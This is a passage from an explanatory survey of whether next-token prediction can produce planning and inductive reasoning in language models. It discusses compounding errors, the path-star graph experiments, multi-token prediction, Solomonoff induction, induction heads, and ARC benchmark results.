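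The algebra is correct, but it describes a real model only if the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalise a version in which the model must also match a single correct response token for token. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so a token that differs from the reference answer may not be an error. LeCun's wording avoids this problem because it refers to a set of correct answers.

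Whether errors are independent across tokens greatly affects how often a model gets long answers right. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its problems and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it gets 51% of its 200-token answers right, compared with 13% if every token had an independent 1% chance of error. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that autoregressive generation does reduce reliability, at a rate that depends on the correlations between output tokens. He also argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, because the context may not determine the answer. That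 ceiling would also apply to a system that wrote the whole answer at once.

Allowing for recovery from errors changes the result even more. Miranda suggests modelling an answer as a process that moves between two states, on track and off track, with some probability of recovery at each step. If a model goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and recovers with probability 0.1, it will be on track about 91% of the time, and this figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes testing whether this model fits real success rates better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

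An external check can also help a model recover from its errors. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, it completes 12% of its proofs. If a proof checker rejects every wrong step and the model has up to three independent attempts at each, it completes 98%. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this reply in general terms, saying that a program around the model could detect errors, backtrack and try something else. This works only as well as the check does, and many questions have no reliable check. A model that judges its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made the error.

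The length of today's chains of thought is also evidence against the simple formula. Olmo 3's attempts in reinforcement learning average over 10,000 tokens. At that length, the formula implies that a model can get half of its answers right only if its fatal error rate is below about 0.007% per token. Either fatal errors are that rare or models recover from most of their errors, and in both cases the formula doesn't predict failure at these lengths. It is still a useful warning about much longer tasks, because any fixed rate of unrepaired errors will eventually ruin them. The proof of Malach's theorem uses the same arithmetic, keeping the total error over $T$ tokens below $\epsilon$ by keeping the error at each token below $\epsilon/T$.

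A related complaint is that always choosing the most likely next token can miss the most likely phrase. Suppose "a" has a probability of 0.6 and "cat", "dog" and "fox" are equally likely to follow it, while "an" has a probability of 0.4 and is always followed by "owl". Software that always takes the most likely token will start with "a" and produce a phrase with a probability of 0.2, even though "an owl" has a probability of 0.4. The chain rule gives the correct probability for all four phrases, although Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe this kind of failure as a breakdown of the chain rule. The failure comes from how the software chooses tokens, which can be changed.

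LeCun also has an objection that does not depend on compounding errors. In a debate with the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder, he argued that predicting tokens works for language because a vocabulary is finite, but that nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. He concludes that understanding the physical world requires systems that predict abstract representations. This argument concerns learning from continuous data, and a model could fail at that and still reason well in mathematics or law. Brown replied that current models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

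### What training can teach: the path-star graph

The compounding-error argument starts from a model that is nearly always right about the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training produces such a model in the first place. They designed a puzzle, the path-star graph, that is easy to solve but on which next-token training fails. Several paths lead out from a central start node, and the task is to write down the one that ends at a given goal. Here is a small version with two paths:

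```
        9 → 2 → 6   (goal)
      ↗
    4   (start)
      ↘
        1 → 8 → 5
```

Instead of the drawing, the model receives a prompt with a shuffled list of the connections (8→5, 4→9, 2→6, 1→8, 4→1, 9→2), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 6. The correct response is 4, 9, 2, 6.

The problem is easy to solve by working backwards from 6. The only connection to 6 comes from 2, and the only connection to 2 comes from 9, which comes from the start, 4. Working forwards is harder because 4 leads to both 9 and 1, and nothing next to either of them in the list shows which path reaches 6.

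Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each node of the response with all the earlier correct nodes in front of it:

| Correct response so far | Node to predict | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Work back from 6, or guess between 9 and 1 |
| 4, 9 | 2 | Find the connection that starts with 9 |
| 4, 9, 2 | 6 | Find the connection that starts with 2 |

After the first choice, the model can find each node by looking up the previous one in the list, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The training text gives the model a similar cue by revealing the correct first choice before the model has to predict the rest.

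Once the model has learned the lookup, it predicts the later nodes almost perfectly and has nothing more to learn from them. Only the first node, 9, still produces a substantial loss. To predict it, the model has to discover the whole backward search at once. If any link in the search is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of five links, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of links. They call the first node the "indecipherable token".

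When the model generates a response on its own, it picks 9 or 1 at random and then follows that path correctly. Half the time it writes 4, 1, 8, 5, which is a valid path but ends in the wrong place.

To test this, they trained models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape, with node labels from a set of 100, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small Transformer, the pretrained Transformer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different architecture that processes text through a running internal state. The table gives the percentage of complete paths that two of the models got right. "2 × 5" means two paths of five nodes each, including the start node.

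| Graph | Guessing | GPT-2 Large, teacher forcing | Mamba, teacher forcing | GPT-2 Large, no teacher | GPT-2 Large, path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary teacher forcing, no model did noticeably better than guessing. The small Transformer scored 49.8% on the easiest graph and 19.1% on the one with five paths. On all but the largest graph, the models had fitted their training examples but failed to apply what they had learned to new graphs of the same kind.

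Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this explanation. Given a random first node, the models followed its path to the end at least 95% of the time on every graph except the largest, just as the lookup would. Given the correct first node, their accuracy barely fell even on paths of 40 nodes, so compounding errors were not the cause. GPT-2 Large still guessed when it was trained to predict only the first node. This suggests that the first node is hard to learn on its own, and that the cheat prevents the later nodes from helping the model learn it.

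Training without a teacher restores that help. The targets stay the same, but a dummy token replaces each correct node in the model's input. In the small example, the model has to predict 9, 2 and 6 from the prompt alone. The prompt gives 6 as the goal, 2 is one step back from 6, and 9 is one step back from 2. Each target is a small step beyond one that the model can already predict, and GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first. With this method, GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs, but the small Transformer solved only the easiest one and Mamba solved none, apparently because they couldn't fit even the training data without the shortcut.

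Reversing the path worked better still. When the response runs from the goal back to the start, the model can find each node with a simple lookup, and the models scored at least 96% on almost every graph. The training was still ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the objective can teach the task if the text presents the steps in a helpful order. This fits Malach's theorem, which requires the intermediate results to come before the answer that depends on them. In the forward version, the first token depends on the entire backward search, which the text does not record beforehand.

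Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a checking program cannot recover a plan from a model that has not learned one. On these graphs, a checker could still find the correct path by making the model try each option in turn, but then the plan would come from the search, not the model. Trying every option takes little computation when there is one decision with two or five options, but ten decisions with five options each would produce nearly ten million combinations.

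### Predicting further ahead

Several groups have since tried to fix the problem by changing what the model predicts. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra outputs that predict the tokens after the next one from the same preceding text. Training still uses teacher forcing, and after training the model can generate one token at a time as before. In the small example, when the response so far is 4, one output has to predict 9 and another has to predict 2. The second output cannot look up 9 to find the 2, because the model hasn't received the 9 yet.

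Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that models trained to predict just one additional token reached 100% accuracy on graphs with two paths of five nodes, using 500,000 training examples. Models trained with next-token prediction stayed at 50% with every amount of data the researchers tried.

They also analysed mathematically how a simplified two-layer Transformer learns the smallest version of the task, with three nodes per path. The extra output has to predict the goal, which trains the first layer to attend to it. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to the goal. With next-token prediction alone, the training signals for the two layers are entangled, and the simplified model fails. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected three-node paths to be easy to learn, so exactly where the failure begins probably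 depends on the network. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern of attention, working backward from the goal, in an eight-layer Transformer on larger graphs.

Huang and colleagues then removed the shortcut altogether by using binary trees, in which every intermediate node branches in two, so the previous node never determines the next. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn the task, and did better with more data and at larger sizes. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut isn't its only benefit.

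They found a similar advantage on two harder puzzles. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token prediction to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. In 3-SAT, the model must find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. Accuracy on 3-SAT did not rise with every added token, since it was 69.5% when the model predicted three tokens and 63.1% when it predicted four.

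*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies path-finding in graphs that a model has to learn during training rather than read in the prompt. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a next-token model found over 90% of paths when its training data included a route to the target from the starting point or one of its neighbours. The model found only about 60% when the nearest known route began two steps away. It had memorised which points were reachable but was poor at joining routes.

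Zhong and colleagues' analysis of a one-layer Transformer suggests how predicting two tokens could help. Suppose the model has learned that B leads to C and that C can reach the target, but not that B can reach it. When the model underestimates the probability of C as the second-next step, training raises B's score as a way to reach the target. The same correction can make the model wrongly treat A as connected to B, though they report that this side effect is limited.

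*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a Transformer to predict its own internal state. At each position, a Transformer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to calculate the probabilities of the next token. The method adds a small network that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. This encourages the Transformer to store all the information relevant to later text in each hidden state, instead of retrieving it from earlier text each time. Developers can discard the small network after training.

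Next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of path-star graphs with up to seven paths of seven nodes each, when trained on 200,000 examples as in the original experiment. Multi-token prediction did not solve all of these graphs. On Countdown, where each model first processed eight filler tokens for extra computation, next-token prediction scored 33.1%. Looking one step further ahead raised this to 39.2% with multi-token prediction and 54.8% with next-latent prediction. Looking eight steps ahead gave 57.3% and 58.7%, respectively. The next-token score is 27 points lower than the one Huang and colleagues report on Countdown, so the results are comparable only within each study.

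The errors on Countdown illustrate a lack of planning. For the numbers 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, a correct solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Most of the models' false calculations were in the last equation. A model would combine the first numbers correctly but unhelpfully, then write a false equation that gave the target.

### How far the results carry over to large models

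The path-star experiments show that next-token training can fail on a task the same network can learn. They don't show how often this happens in large language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan say they have not demonstrated the failure in very large models or worked out which tasks would cause it, and that it may not occur in ordinary text generation.

There are good reasons to expect large models to do better. The training texts for the puzzle contained only graphs and forward paths, so they never showed the useful backward search. Ordinary text contains many worked solutions in which the steps come before the answer, and a model that has learned backward search from other text may not need to discover it from a single token. A model can also write the backward path in its chain of thought before answering, which makes the forward path easy to find. Reinforcement learning can reward this without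 showing the model any part of the correct answer beforehand. But a model that had to answer immediately would still receive only a right-or-wrong signal on the decisive first step.

The effect can also be much milder than on path-star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer to add three-digit numbers, where the leading digit of the sum may depend on carries from the digits to its right. The model needed fewer examples when trained without a teacher than with ordinary training, and fewer still when it wrote the sum in reverse. The order of the text affected how quickly the model learned, but did not reduce it to guessing.

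Changing the architecture doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wyatt and colleagues list Mamba among the alternatives to next-token prediction, but developers can also train Mamba to predict next tokens. On the path-star graphs, it failed in the same way as the Transformers. Wyatt and colleagues also list systems that write a plan first, reason in hidden states, or repeatedly refine a whole text instead of writing it from left to right.

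The gains from the new objectives are much smaller on general language tasks. Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on eight standard benchmarks. Next-token prediction averaged 58.8% and multi-token prediction 58.7%. The best version of next-latent prediction averaged 59.2%, but the gain was not consistent across tasks. All the new objectives made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token of the web text, raising perplexity from 10.5 to between 10.8 and 11.2.

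These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense with short answers, so they probably wouldn't show an improvement in planning. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Gloeckle and colleagues in which multi-token prediction substantially improved results in mathematics and programming, and they note that DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, used a version of it. Developers evidently find the method useful, but it also speeds up generation, so its adoption isn't clear evidence that next-token prediction left a serious gap in reasoning.

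Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same structure as their graphs. If a friend's betrayal turns out in the last chapter to have been a ruse, the author had to plan the ruse before writing the betrayal. A model in training receives the betrayal and the clues first, so it can predict the resolution from them without learning to plan one. They conjecture that a model trained only on raw stories would invent arbitrary twists and then force an explanation. They did not test this, and other researchers have since found signs of planning in models trained on ordinary text.

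## How could inductive reasoning arise from predicting text?

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from particular cases and applying it to new ones. Much text follows rules, from the grammar of a language to the steps of a calculation. Although pretraining doesn't require a model to state these rules, a model that has learned them can usually predict the text better than one that hasn't.

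### Why finding the rule improves prediction

Suppose a list begins 2, 4, 8, and its writer drew every number at random from the same set, with repeats allowed. That set was either the six powers of two from 2 to 64 or the fifty even numbers from 2 to 100. Lists drawn from the even numbers are ten times as common, so before any number appears, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the even numbers.

Both sets contain 2, 4 and 8, so the list fits both rules. But a writer using the powers of two would produce these three numbers with a probability of (1/6)³, or 1 in 216, while a writer using the even numbers would do so with a probability of (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

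$$\frac{P(\text{powers} \mid 2,4,8)}{P(\text{even} \mid 2,4,8)} = \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{(1/6)^3}{(1/50)^3} \approx 58$$

Odds of 58 to 1 give powers of two a probability of about 98%, up from 45% after the 2 and 87% after the 4.

An ideal predictor predicts the next number by averaging the two rules' predictions, weighted by each rule's probability. The number 16 gets a probability of 0.983 × 1/6 + 0.017 × 1/50, or about 0.16. The number 10 gets only 0.017 × 1/50, or about 0.0003, because it fits only the even-number rule. If 16 comes next, the loss is 1.8. A predictor that used only the even-number rule would give 16 a probability of 0.02 and have a loss of 3.9.

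The example takes both rules as given, so it doesn't explain how a model could learn them. A model could also predict 16 because it has memorised the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, which appears in many texts. Memorising works less well for arithmetic in general. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a model that has learned the procedure for addition can predict all the answers, including ones it has never seen. Training on prediction therefore favours general rules where they cover many cases compactly, but it also favours any shortcut that works on the training text, as the path-star experiments showed.

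### Compression and Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Better predictions also allow better compression. A suitable code can store a token of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total loss in base-2 logarithms is roughly the length of the compressed text. Each number on the list takes 2.6 bits with the rule "powers of two" and 5.6 with the rule "even numbers". But "powers of two" is the rarer rule, so it takes more bits to specify, and prior odds of 10 to 1 against it correspond to 3.3 extra bits. One number saves only 3.1 bits, but two save 6.2, which is why "powers of two" became the more probable rule at the second number. The minimum description length principle generalises this by preferring the rule that minimises the total bits needed to describe both the rule and the data.

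In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every rule that a computer can follow. His ideal predictor considers all possible programs for a universal computer $U$ and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

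The probability that a symbol $a$ comes next is $M(xa)/M(x)$, suitably normalised. Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any source that a program can describe, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to a finite total, even over an endless sequence. This total has an upper limit proportional to the length of the shortest such program. In this ideal case, a system that only predicts the next symbol eventually predicts as well as one given the rule from the start.

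The theory sets no limit on computation. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce the required output. The weight given to each program also depends on the choice of universal computer, which can matter a lot when there is little data. A language model has a fixed size and does a limited amount of computation per token, and training adjusts its parameters gradually instead of comparing all programs. Solomonoff's proof doesn't imply that this process will find a short program. The theory makes it reasonable to look for induction in a good predictor, but we can't use it to determine how much a particular model has.

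A very small system shows that compression can find rules in practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, which Liao and Gu built to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and adjusts them to minimise the puzzle's description length, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, but only 4% in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

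### How a model could learn a task from its prompt

Given "sea → mer, bread → pain, dog →", a pretrained language model can continue with "chien", although the word "French" doesn't appear in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. The model does it without adjusting its weights, so it has to rely on procedures it acquired during training.

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that the model is doing something like the calculation with 2, 4 and 8. They assume that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as its topic and format, that affects all of its text. Inferring the concept from the start of a document helps to predict the rest. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, the same habit leads the model to infer what they have in common:

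$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\, P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $c$ ranges over the possible concepts. A prompt made of separate examples doesn't look like an ordinary document, because the text jumps from one example to the next. Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor can still identify the concept from enough examples, if the examples clearly distinguish it from the alternatives. Their proof assumes that hidden Markov models generate the documents, so each token depends on a hidden state that changes step by step.

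Real text is much more complicated than that. The account also explains only how a model recognises a concept it already has, not how it could learn a new one. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents, the networks failed on prompts that used concepts absent from training.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that Transformers can learn a general procedure for induction if their training tasks are varied enough, at least for a simple family of rules. They trained the networks to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. Networks trained on few distinct relationships behaved like a Bayesian who believed that only those relationships existed. Networks trained on more than a certain number also inferred new relationships, and came close to a standard statistical method that allows for every linear relationship.

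Some evidence also suggests that large models aren't strictly Bayesian. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's predictions should stay the same on average as it generates more data from them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested several language models for this property and found violations. Describing a model as approximately Bayesian may still be useful, but then the approximation also needs to be explained.

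*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposes a mechanism based on attention heads, the parts of a Transformer layer that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. Suppose a story introduces a character called "Zorbin Tak" and later reaches the word "Zorbin" again. A head in an early layer has already recorded, at the position of "Tak", that the preceding token was "Zorbin". At the second "Zorbin", an induction head in a later layer finds that record and raises the probability of "Tak" as the next token. The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, so this is a simple case of what Shea calls non-content-specific computation.

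Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text, an ability called in-context learning. Single-layer models, which can't combine two heads as induction requires, did not show this change. Removing the heads from small models sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

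Copying is not the same as inductive reasoning. An induction head can't produce 16 by copying after 2, 4, 8, because no 16 has appeared yet. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would help with tasks such as translation. But they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied learning from examples and found that it depends mainly on other heads, which build a compact representation of the task. Many of these heads began as induction heads earlier in training, so simple copying may be a step towards a more general mechanism.

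### Do abilities appear suddenly with scale?

Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many tasks, including arithmetic, on which accuracy stayed near chance across a range of sizes and then rose steeply. If rule-finding appeared in this way, failures in today's models would be weak evidence that larger models would also fail.

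In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the jumps usually come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. As models grow, their accuracy on each token might rise steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%. If errors are independent, the proportion of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models' scores rose smoothly with size instead of jumping. They also made image networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

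This explains many of the curves, but a harsh metric is sometimes the right one, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. We also can't tell when a model will become useful from a smooth curve for single tokens alone. Not all sudden changes are artefacts of scoring, either. The formation of induction heads is visible in the loss itself, though it happens during the training of a single model, not between models of different sizes.

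Millière and Buckner distinguish the speed of the change from the claim that predicting text can produce abilities nobody deliberately trained. They note that researchers can often trace such abilities to the training data afterwards. For example, a model that produces plausible chess moves is less surprising if its data included thousands of game transcripts.

*MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on mathematics with altered rules, which they must work out from solved examples in the prompt. To compare rule-finding across model sizes, the table gives average accuracy in per cent for several sizes of the Qwen2.5 family and for GPT-5.

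| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 19.0 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 19.7 | 33.0 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |

Without examples, most models score just under 20%, probably because ordinary mathematics happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. The relevant measure is the gain from examples. The model with 1.5 billion weights gains almost nothing, while the one with 3 billion gains ten points from eight examples. From 3 billion weights up, the benefit of 64 or 512 examples grows gradually with model size. There may therefore be a threshold between 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but the change might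 look gradual if the scoring gave partial credit.

### ARC-AGI-2 and other tests of rule inference

In a fair test of induction, the examples must be enough to determine the rule. The list 2, 4, 8 is not enough, since continuing it with 10 would be an unlikely guess but not a logical mistake. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) makes sufficient examples an explicit design principle for its text games, where a model has to infer rules from demonstrations and use them in a task with several steps. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) also tests inductive reasoning, with games whose aim is to discover a rule.

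ARC is the best-known test of this kind. François Chollet published the original in 2019. Each puzzle follows a different rule and requires only basic concepts such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Most puzzles give two to four demonstrations. The official score comes from unpublished puzzles, so that models can't have memorised the answers. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse than people on these easier puzzles.

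ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has more complex rules. Chollet and colleagues report that at least two members of the public solved every puzzle without training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts average human accuracy at 60%, compared with 76% on ARC-AGI-1. AI systems have gone from almost total failure to well above the human average in sixteen months:

| System | Reported | ARC-AGI-2 score |
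|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| Winner of the ARC Prize 2025 competition | late 2025 | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement harness | late 2025 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |

The last two scores come from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, and are the best each model achieved at any level of effort. The scores in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the systems faced different sets of puzzles and had very different budgets, but the overall change is far too large for these differences to explain. In March 2026, the survey found that single frontier models lost 40% to 63% of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

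A model can't memorise the answers to unpublished puzzles, but it can still become familiar with the type of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 "green" and the digit 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC. The researchers conclude that the training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, and that models can now overfit even to a test with hidden questions if those resemble the public ones. They say they can't determine how much this raises scores. ARC-AGI-3 has an entirely different format, in which a system must discover the rules by acting in an unfamiliar environment.

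### Right answers and the rules behind them

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025) therefore asked three reasoning models to state the rule as well as give the answer on 480 ConceptARC tasks. They classified each stated rule by hand as the one the puzzle designer intended, an unintended one that still fit the demonstrations, or wrong.

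When the grids were written as digits, o3 got up to 77% of the answers right and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to sort the least frequent values and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that encoded each colour, and remove the first two. This also fitted the demonstrations, but it failed on the new grid.

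A model may not have used the rule it states, but Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule agreed with the model's answer in over 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less certain. About 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody had collected rules for people's wrong answers. People also worked from coloured pictures, while the models received digits, which have an order that colours lack. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts.

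In Bayesian terms, a model and a person can infer different rules from the same demonstrations because they start with different prior odds. Claude did infer its rule about the least frequent values from the examples, but few people would consider that rule, and it would soon fail on other puzzles about the middle of something. The study is therefore stronger evidence against human-like abstraction than against rule inference in general. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the study, says the difference matters in practice because people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust these systems, including in fields where answers are hard to check. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says it is more productive to discuss what the models can do.

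Scores can also underestimate a model. When o3 received the puzzles as images and could run Python code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) proposes more generally that failures on ARC may come from errors in perception, and that researchers should test perception separately.

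In a follow-up, *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether newer models can use a rule in more than one way. They gave five models the demonstrations from ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and set five tasks for each puzzle: write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, and two open models solved 63% and 73%. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share it solved. On 50 new puzzles made for the study, the share with all five tasks passed was between 1% and 8%.

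Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a solver who understands the rule but is sometimes careless. A more telling result in *PotARCin* is that when a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle but failed one of three other tasks, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time, so it had formulated the rule but usually not applied it. However, most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and the five tasks had no human baseline, so it isn't clear how far a person would fall short of a perfect score.

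Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency within a single kind of task. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test grids each, and checked by hand that the demonstrations determined the rule. The best of the eight open reasoning models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of test grids overall, doing best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on counting (33%). If it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have completed only about 1% of the puzzles, so it must have applied some rules reliably and many others only partly or unreliably.

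### Why size alone can't explain the scores

Within a model family, bigger models do better on these puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues report 33% for the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, about half the score of the one with 27 billion. But Qwen3-32B, an earlier model with more weights than either, got only 10.5%, so other changes between the two generations mattered more than size.

Post-training, which all the reasoning models in these studies had, is one likely cause. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The amount of computation used to answer also matters. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 reasoning tokens, and the more intensive Deep Think version wrote 138,000. The harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% refined answers through repeated attempts with feedback, without changing the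 model's weights. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Training on the right examples can even make up for a network's small size. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, where o3 solved 3.0%. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network of 18 million weights on the demonstrations from their own puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77% with 24. The second score beat every large model's, though the large models had only three demonstrations. These small networks can only solve grid puzzles, but their results make it hard to treat an ARC score as a measure of what a model learned from pretraining on text.

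To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to compare base models of different sizes, pretrained on the same text with all ARC material removed. Each model would get one attempt per puzzle and the same limit on how much it could write before answering.

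## What have researchers found inside trained models?

Researchers can't tell from a correct answer to a grid puzzle which rule the model used, and the model's own statement of its rule may be wrong. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also read every number the network calculates on the way to an output, and they can change some of these numbers, called activations, partway through and let the calculation continue. Each layer produces hundreds or thousands of unlabeled activations for every token.

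### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a model is about to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The right verb is "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To test whether the model's activations record the subject's number, researchers collect many such sentences and save the activations at the last word. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

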